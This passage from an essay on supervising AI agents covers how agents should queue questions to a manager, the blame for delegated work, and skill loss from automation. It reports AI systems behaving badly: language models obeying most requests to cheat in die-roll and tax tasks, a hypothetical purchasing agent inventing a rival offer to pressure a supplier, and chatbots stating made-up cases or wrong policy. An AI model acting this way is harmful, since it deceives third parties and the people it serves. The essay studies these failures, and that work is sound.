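1. Agents can send questions to the manager. Each agent asks about its missing fact at most once.
2. The manager turns out to be available or not, with a fixed probability. If available, the manager answers one question, which need not be the oldest.
3. Each agent searches the records once, does one step of its other work, or waits. An agent that has already asked can keep searching, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer first.

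A purchase is complete when the agent has the missing fact and has finished its other work. There is a penalty for each period a purchase remains unfinished, which is larger if the purchase is urgent. There are also penalties for each search, for each question, because it interrupts the manager, and for each answer, because it takes the manager's time. A withdrawn question incurs only the interruption penalty.

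Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the records contain the fact, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they missed it. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure, the next search succeeds with probability 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21, and after two, 0.075/0.55, or about 0.14. By then, the probability that the records contain the fact has dropped from 0.60 to about 0.27.

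Suppose the agent has finished its other work and has already asked the manager for an answer. An answer costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time, so an answer takes two periods on average. A successful search would save 3. If a search costs 0.1, it is worth trying while its chance of success is above 3.3%, which is the case until five searches have failed. When the agent should first ask depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three.

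One might expect an agent with plenty of other work to put off asking. Wang and colleagues show that it may do better to ask sooner. Take a case where one search settles whether the records contain the fact, and there is a 50% chance that they do. A search again costs 0.1, the other costs are all 1, and the manager is available half the time. The model gives these expected costs:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
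|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One step of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent might as well search if it would otherwise be idle while it waits for the manager. But if it still has prices to compare, it can do that while it waits, and searching would take time away from that work.

Asking at once gains the second agent only 0.05 out of 3.60, but it raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. The result depends on putting the right value on the manager's time, and a company that sets it too low will get agents that interrupt too often. But it does show that asking few questions is not reliable evidence that an agent is good. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests with repeated searches, another step of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings.

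### Which question to answer first

When several questions are waiting, the manager has to decide which to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no urgency score based only on the facts about each question's own purchase always gives the best order when the manager answers the highest score first. Ranking reviews by savings per minute could go wrong because some reviews didn't fit into the time left, but here a ranking can fail even though every answer takes the same time.

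Their example has three purchases, each missing a fact. A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that old orders contain its missing fact. B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance that old orders contain its fact. C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the manager knows its fact. One search settles whether old orders contain the fact. Searches and questions cost very little. The manager is always available but answers only one question per period.

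| Open purchases | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B open, the manager should answer A, because it is urgent and B loses little by waiting. If C is also waiting, the manager should answer B first and let A's agent search. That search will probably succeed, which leaves the manager free for C in the next period. If the manager answers A instead, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both still be waiting. A score based on each purchase alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it would get one of them wrong.

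Finding the best order exactly takes too much computation when there are many agents, so Wang and colleagues estimate the total cost from smaller problems. They calculate what each purchase would cost if the manager handled only that purchase, then add the extra cost of sharing the manager for every pair. Suppose two agents cannot continue without an answer, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent agent goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. The policy always takes the step with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost.

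In tests on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. The policy cut costs by an average of 18% compared with never searching and always asking about the most urgent task, by 29% compared with searching once and then asking, and by 31% compared with asking in random order.

Most of those savings came from having each agent weigh searching against asking as if it had the manager to itself, rather than from the pairs. This simpler policy was only 1.24% above the lowest possible cost. The pairs matter more as the line gets longer. In larger simulations, the saving over the simpler policy grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A manager with four agents would get most of the benefit by having each one check the records when that is likely to work.

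Wang and colleagues also had a language model carry out sets of four purchases, with a script acting as the manager. The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times. The policy based on pairs had the lowest average cost in every setting, though it tied with two others in one. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, it beat the simpler policy by 11% on average, but that setting had only ten sets of purchases, and the savings varied widely.

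### When the answers can be wrong

In this model, the manager always answers correctly, every successful search finds the right fact, and agents never act on a guess. The experiments on approval prompts make the first assumption hard to accept for a busy person. A manager answering a fifth question in a row may give the delivery time for the wrong purchase.

Allowing for wrong answers can change what an agent should do in the example. Suppose 1 answer in 20 is wrong, and each wrong answer adds a penalty of 20. This raises the average cost of an answer by 1. For the agent with one step of other work left, the cost is then 4.30 if it asks at once and 4.10 if it searches first, so it should now search first. The records can also mislead, since last year's acceptable delivery time may be out of date. Wang and colleagues list both wrong searches and guesses as future work.

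The model also treats the manager's availability in one period as unrelated to their availability in the next. Real managers tend to check in, answer several questions and leave for a meeting. Wang and colleagues note that agents should then have their questions ready for the start of the visit. The system also needs estimates of how often the manager is available and how likely a search is to work. When the researchers set availability 20 percentage points too low, the policy's cost averaged only 0.74% above the lowest possible, but in one case it was 10% above.

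Some companies already adjust how often their agents pass cases to staff. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can change its customer-service agents' thresholds for doing so when staffing is tight. This is sensible in the model, because an agent always knows whether its search has succeeded. But a real agent may give a customer the wrong answer without any sign of trouble. Raising the threshold on a busy day then saves staff time by letting more of those answers through, without making the agent any more reliable.

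The model doesn't account for the attention that finished work also takes. A completed purchase disappears from the line, but the manager in the box example would still have a contract to read.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

Anthropic's study of its own company, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that by August 2026, agents under employees' direct supervision were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It concludes that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. The study's sources include usage records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The article adds that the sixfold figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own, and that with those included, agent hours had already overtaken human hours in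 March.

Claude spends about 80% of the time in a session at Anthropic waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The title quotes an Anthropic employee. The share of interactive sessions that employees spend on managing agents, which the company calls "meta-work", has risen from 10% to 22%. The 10% and 22% figures are shares of sessions, not of working hours.

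Even employees in non-technical jobs would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the report's estimates by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
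| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, and an engineer who spent 40 of them just reading would get through about 9% of the text. Much of it probably doesn't need reading, such as an agent's notes to itself or code that other software tests. But the engineer usually has to choose which 9% to read without having seen the rest.

Software engineers at the company also submitted five times as many code changes as six months earlier. If they spend the same total time reviewing as before, each change gets a fifth of the attention. Employees have responded partly by automating supervision. Hochstein's examples from the report include having one agent review another's output, giving agents performance reviews, and building an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This automation frees up attention, but employees then have to check that the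 reviewing and sorting agents work.

### Why idle agents need not be a loss

Hochstein observes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and often it doesn't. In the queueing table, a manager with 20 agents handles 12 requests an hour, and each agent is waiting or under attention 80% of the time. With eight agents, that share falls to about half, but the manager still handles 11.6 requests an hour. The extra 12 agents account for most of the idle time, yet closing them would slightly reduce the work done. The idle share mainly reflects how many agents a person has opened.

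Nights and weekends can produce the same figure. If an agent works for three hours in the afternoon and then waits twelve hours overnight, it has spent 80% of the session waiting, even if its user answers first thing in the morning.

While an agent waits for a reply, its model produces no text and uses very little computing power. Waiting mainly delays the work, and how much that matters depends on when somebody needs it. If a contract is due on Friday and the draft is ready on Tuesday, it can wait until Wednesday without harm. If the company's web shop is down and an agent needs permission to restart it, the company loses sales with every minute of delay.

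Trying to keep agents busy can do harm. A manager who can review four contracts a day gains nothing from giving agents enough work to produce ten drafts, unless six are sent without review. Letting agents proceed without waiting for an answer also keeps them busy. If the agent that sent the box contract at eleven at night had waited for the manager until eight the next morning, it would have been idle for nine hours, but the manager would have had a chance to notice the extra zero before the contract went to the supplier.

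Waiting does harm when an urgent request sits unnoticed among trivial ones, and agents are poor at signalling which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer from the report who compared them to people who demand help with opening a juice box as urgently as someone with a bleeding finger. Agents' requests would be more useful if they included when the agent needs the answer, what it cannot do until then, and whether the step it wants to take can be reversed. If an agent writes, "I need the latest delivery date by three o'clock or the order can't go out today, and I'm comparing prices meanwhile," the manager can finish reading a contract before answering.

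An agent that sorts requests can help with this. The example of the three purchases suggests that it should see all the open requests together rather than rely on each agent's rating of how urgent its own request is. But the sorting agent can also put a serious request at the bottom of the list, where the manager may never look. The developers described by Long and colleagues treated an unusually long delay as a reason to inspect a session, and the manager could likewise inspect any request that has been at the bottom since the morning.

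## Who answers for delegated work

A manager with twenty agents can approve about twelve requests an hour and has the right to refuse any of them. If an approved request turns out badly, colleagues will treat the approval as the manager's decision, even if the manager knew too little to judge the request and so decided very little. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on whether they had the time, knowledge and power to prevent the harm.

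### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager can keep formal authority while real authority passes to whoever has the information.

In one economic model, a principal (such as a manager) and an agent (such as an employee) can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects all look alike at first. Both people have to work to learn what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Some projects are so bad that a person who has learned nothing would rather choose none than pick one blindly.

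An informed principal picks the project that suits them best, whatever the agent proposes. An uninformed principal accepts an informed agent's proposal, because it is better on average than doing nothing and the principal knows of no better one.

Suppose the principal is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the agent with probability e = 0.9. The principal has formal authority over every case but decides only 20% of them. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only the agent is informed, so the agent in effect decides. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed, and things stay as they were.

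The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is what the principal's favourite project would earn, α is the share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. If B is $1,000 and α is 0.7, the payoff is $704 before subtracting g(E).

If the principal raised E to 0.5 and the agent worked as hard as before, the payoff would rise to $815. But an agent has less reason to investigate when the principal is likely to overrule the result. If e fell to 0.5, the payoff would be $675, so closer supervision would leave the principal worse off even if it cost nothing.

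The principal could also give up the right to overrule. That right matters only when both the principal and the agent are informed, which happens in 18% of cases here, and giving it up would cost $54 if nobody changed their effort. The agent would then investigate more, but in this example the extra effort could never make up for the loss, because even an agent who was always informed would earn the principal only $700. With α at 0.8, giving up the right would pay if it raised e above 0.96.

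An AI agent doesn't put in less effort when a manager checks its work closely and may overrule it. The rest of Aghion and Tirole's argument still applies. They list overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority, and a manager with twenty agents is likely to face both.

The model assumes that an agent who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing. This is too generous to AI, because an AI agent that has misread the offers may recommend a supplier anyway, and an uninformed manager will approve. Some of the 8% of cases in which nothing happened would then end in signed contracts that nobody understood.

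Keeping only the right to reverse a decision weakens control further. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the agent starts a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. The principal stops it only if the loss from continuing is larger than that cost. If cancelling a box contract costs $300, the manager will let a $200 mistake stand even after noticing it.

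### How a better AI can weaken human effort

People may work less hard when an AI does part of their job. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the same model to study this. In this version, the AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E and needs no motivation. The person still has to work to find an option, and that work is wasted if the AI's choice prevails.

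In a simple version of the model, where the AI's choice takes precedence, the person's chance of finding an option is 1 − E. In the table, the person's favourite option is assumed to be worth 90% as much to the organisation as the best one.

| AI finds the best option | Person finds an option | Organisation's payoff, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 77.6% |
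| 50% | 50% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 90.9% |

This organisation is worse off with an AI that succeeds half the time than with no AI. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time to be worth using.

Giving the person the final say can help. If the person gets half as much personal benefit from the AI's choice as from their own favourite, and the AI succeeds half the time, a person with the final say has a 75% chance of finding an option. The organisation's payoff then rises from 72.5% to 80%, still below the 90% it would get without AI.

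Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI to keep people working. It might even use an AI biased towards options the person dislikes, which they call "antagonistic AI". If a nearly perfect AI is available, the organisation should let it decide and stop depending on the person.

The model is theoretical and uses no data on how people behave. The person in it looks for an option in case the AI finds none, but doesn't check the AI's choice for errors, so the model doesn't predict how many errors a reviewer will miss.

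Like Aghion and Tirole's model, it shows that people can have good reasons to try less. A break may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who expects their work to make no difference. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job. If a company installs a better agent and leaves its reviewers with less reason to check the work, it shares responsibility for what they miss.

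### Whether machines leave a responsibility gap

In the models, someone always has the right to decide, but some philosophers doubt that this is enough to make anyone responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating instructions describe what it will do, which gives the operator control. For example, the operator is responsible if a properly used candle burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

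Machines that learn during use disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which causes an expensive missed meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted what it would do. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thinks society has to face the gap because giving up learning machines is not realistic.

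The language model inside an agent usually doesn't change while a customer uses it, but users still can't predict exactly what the agent will do with an open-ended request. The argument therefore applies to agents too, for a somewhat different reason.

The manager in the box example could not have predicted the extra zero, but knew that agents make mistakes and still let this one send contracts unread. Matthias considers a similar reply in a footnote. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue and adds that there may be no safe alternative to sell. The manager did have a safe alternative, because they could have asked the agent for a draft.

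In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman groups the replies to Matthias by whether their authors believe in the gap and whether it worries them. Daniel Tigard, one of the sceptics, treats responsibility in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

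In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that they are sometimes welcome. Suppose a hospital has one bed left and two patients who need it. A machine that chose between them could spare a doctor a terrible decision. But the family of the patient who didn't get the bed would lose a person they could question.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. Kiener thinks the driver does not deserve blame but still owes the parents an answer, which means acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and describing the precautions he took. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against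 harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

If an AI drives the lorry instead, several people may meet both conditions, including the engineers, the testers, the designers of the warning screen and the user. The practical difficulty is then dealing with so many people who owe an answer.

The dispute is about what responsibility is for. Other philosophers hold people answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident does not reflect his. Kiener admits he has no conclusive argument against them. On his account, the parents may have nobody to blame, but they can ask several people for an explanation.

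Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) likewise separate gaps in blame from gaps in people's ability to explain what happened. A company can close the second kind by keeping records and naming someone to explain them, even where nobody deserves blame. Naming someone matters because if many people are answerable and each refers the injured party to the next, the result can look much like a gap from outside. Tomašev and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when agents pass work on to other agents.

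### Meaningful control and misplaced blame

In a 2018 paper on autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which would keep someone responsible without requiring a person to direct every action. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

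The box purchase failed the tracking condition because the quantity in the contract did not follow from the manager's aim of having enough boxes for the company's orders. It also failed the tracing condition if nobody at the company understood that the agent could get a quantity wrong. Having a person approve the contract without reading it would have put someone "in the loop" but met neither condition. A program that compared the contract with the original order would help with tracking, even while the manager slept.

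The conditions do not specify whose reasons count. The manager may want the lowest price, the finance director may want a short contract, and the supplier may want honest negotiation. An agent that follows the manager's wishes perfectly could still treat the supplier badly, so a company has to settle some of these conflicts before it can say whether the agent is under control.

When an automated system fails, people often blame the person nearest to it, even if that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France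 Flight 447.

A later case shows how hard it can be to tell misplaced blame from deserved blame. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, alone in the car, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing factors.

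The driver knew the job was to watch the road, was able to brake, and might have had time to do so if watching. The driver therefore bore some responsibility for the death. But Uber had assigned one person to a long, dull watch, and it could have learned from decades of research how badly people do at that. Uber also had more time than the driver to prevent the death and controlled many more of the conditions that led to it.

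A person who approves agents' actions is at similar risk. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so a record that an employee clicked "allow" is weak evidence that they were unusually careless.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

People can also find it convenient not to know what an agent will do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned the reported total in cents, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

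In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves. A second group told a machine what to report for each number. A third chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine on, and a fourth set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results for people who delegated were almost the same in both experiments.

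| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing its training examples | About 50% |
| By setting its goal | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to state what they want the machine to do. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest just 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. The stakes were also tiny, since people could gain at most about 25 cents by cheating.

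The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked the model for no more cheating than they asked the human. In this die task and a second task about reporting income for tax, humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

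Köbis and colleagues tried three safeguards on four models. One message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third banned misreporting. They put each message either in the model's general instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die task, three of the four models still mostly cheated under every other combination of message and placement. Such a ban is hard to use widely because somebody has to write one for each task.

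The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about people's instructions doesn't depend on language models, because the machines in the first two experiments were simple programs.

A person who sets a dial to "maximize profit" has the time, knowledge and power to choose differently, and so does a manager who tells an AI purchasing agent to get the price down whatever it takes. If the agent then invents a rival offer to frighten a supplier, nobody ordered the lie, but the manager chose not to rule it out. A human assistant might have refused to tell it. The company shares the blame if it judges its buyers on price alone or gives them software that lets them set a goal but no limits.

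Köbis and colleagues recommend against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and suggest always giving people the option not to delegate. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in the language-model experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and these duties only partly match the test of time, knowledge and power. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. The high-risk rules probably don't cover the box-buying agent, but they do cover software that the same company uses to screen job applicants.

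*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

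| What the overseer needs | What the Act requires | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of the system's capacities and limits, correct interpretation of its output, and awareness of automation bias | 14(4)(a) to (c) |
| | Competence and training | 26(2) |
| Power | The ability to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | 14(4)(d) |
| | A "stop" button or similar way to halt it safely | 14(4)(e) |
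| | Authority | 26(2) |
| Time | Nothing explicit, though "necessary support" could include it | 26(2) |

A recruiter with the training and authority to reject the software's ranking may still have to review 300 applications by lunchtime. A court or regulator could interpret "necessary support" or the requirement that oversight be effective as requiring a manageable workload, but neither article limits the number of cases per person.

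The Act also divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Laux and Ruschemeier examine this division in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Under Article 14, providers must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, while Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, doesn't mention it. Yet the deployer sets the overseers' workload and targets, which the provider may never see. Awareness is also a modest aim, since a recruiter can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong ranking.

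Article 14(5) goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Other parts of Article 26 place duties on the organisation itself. The organisation must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The logs could help decide who was at fault. If they show that a recruiter spent four seconds on each application, the next question is how many the employer had assigned.

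None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already in use by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

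Ben Green objected that full compliance with rules of this kind would not show that oversight works. An organisation could train its recruiters, give them a stop button and record that they used it twice a year, without learning how many wrong rankings they accepted.

### Two rulings under older law

Courts have held people responsible for AI output under existing rules. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and its output included court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them without checking them. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and when the court asked for copies, the two men submitted fake extracts. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly.

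Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. Both men could have held the filing back, and checking whether a decision exists takes minutes. Schwartz said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. That might have partly excused the first mistake, but it did not excuse the two men for standing by the cases after the court had questioned them, which weighed heavily in the ruling. The firm was also partly responsible, because its research database gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases.

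The second ruling concerned a company, Air Canada. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused the claim and pointed out that the answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

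In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

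Air Canada could have tested the chatbot against its own fare rules before any customer used it, and could have corrected or removed it at any time. Moffatt could have opened the link, but had no particular reason to doubt the answer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case suggests how a judge may reason but doesn't settle the law. Neither ruling decides what happens when an agent makes a mistake that reasonable checks would have missed.

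### What the person and the organisation can each prevent

The tribunal did not need to find an Air Canada employee to blame, and a supplier shouldn't have to either. The company chose the agent, benefits from its work and can pay for its mistakes, so it should answer to outsiders no matter who inside was at fault. It can then decide separately whether to blame an employee.

Suppose a company sends a buyer 40 draft contracts a day, and each takes an hour to review properly. The buyer can review eight in an eight-hour day. Whoever set the workload has in effect decided that the other 32 will go out without a proper review, even if the buyer's name is on all 40. If one of those 32 contains an extra zero, the person who set the workload is more responsible than the buyer. If the buyer had time to review the contract but approved it unread, the buyer is also at fault.

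Only the company can hire another reviewer, cap the value of contracts the agent may send, or plant errors to find out how many its buyers catch. The buyer often knows things the company doesn't, such as what the boxes are for or which supplier was late last winter, and would have less reason to use that knowledge if only the company were responsible. If responsibility fell only on the buyer, the company could add more agents without bearing the cost of the errors the buyer misses.

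A company can divide responsibility more fairly by deciding beforehand who reviews what. It should name one person to review each kind of contract, limit how many that person must review in a day, and let them return the rest unreviewed. The right to return contracts does little good if using it harms the reviewer's career. The manager who set the limit should explain any losses that result from it.

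A person who uses an agent at home has no employer to share the blame, but the agent's provider controls the default settings, the warnings and what the user can see. If a dot makes a bad purchase while following its user's clear limits, the user chose those limits. If it ignores them, the user had little power to prevent that, and OpenAI had much more.

In the box example, the manager was asleep when the agent sent the contract and could not have stopped it then. But the manager had set the task that afternoon, knew that agents make mistakes and could have asked for a draft. That is enough to make the manager partly responsible. If the company had configured the agent to send every contract automatically and the manager had no way to change this, whoever chose that setting would have to do most of the explaining.

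## How delegation affects the skills needed to supervise

The purchasing manager learned to check contracts by comparing offers and drafting contracts by hand for years. If an agent does both, the manager gets less practice and may slowly become worse at spotting the agent's mistakes.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues, using industrial plants and some examples from aircraft, that automation leaves operators needing more skill than before, with fewer chances to maintain it. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails. Failures are rare, so the operator gets little practice at running the plant. Taking over is also harder than the old routine work, because something has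 usually gone wrong already.

Only some of these steps rest on studies.

| Step | Support that Bainbridge gives |
|---|---|
| Experienced operators adjust a plant smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly | Several studies of operators |
| Physical skills deteriorate without use | None cited |
| People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use | A comparison with forgotten school subjects |
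| Operators need time to work out what the plant is doing | Manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control |
| People cannot watch for rare events for long | Laboratory studies, including Mackworth's |
| Later operators will lack the skills that earlier ones learned by hand | "Some concern", without data |

The central step in Bainbridge's argument is that operators lose skill. She supports it with general observations about memory and practice, not with a study of operators before and after automation.

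If the argument is right, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training supervisors. A manager who reviews five contracts a week will see a faulty one about once a month if the agent gets 1 in 20 wrong, but only about once every four years if it gets 1 in 1,000 wrong.

### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of one function, such as analysing information, or also took over a later one, such as choosing an action. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

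| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped people perform better while it was working, but made them perform worse when they suddenly had to do the task themselves. They also tended to know less about what the system was doing. The effect on workload was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

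The harm was greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but the figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of them measured performance after a failure. The finding suggests that a manager should let the agent lay out the offers but choose the supplier personally.

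Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting behaviour in complex workplaces apply here too. In addition, most participants were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose. The experiments therefore show that people struggle to take over a task they have not been following, which is a different problem from forgetting how to do it.

### Colonoscopy after regular use of AI

Evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

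Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

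After introducing AI, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. So the doctors weren't reserving AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But the comparison between the periods before and after AI was introduced was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, different patients or some other trend could explain the fall in detection. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, so a problem at a single centre is unlikely to explain it.

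Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may still have known how to find adenomas but searched less thoroughly after getting used to the marks on the screen.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

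| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
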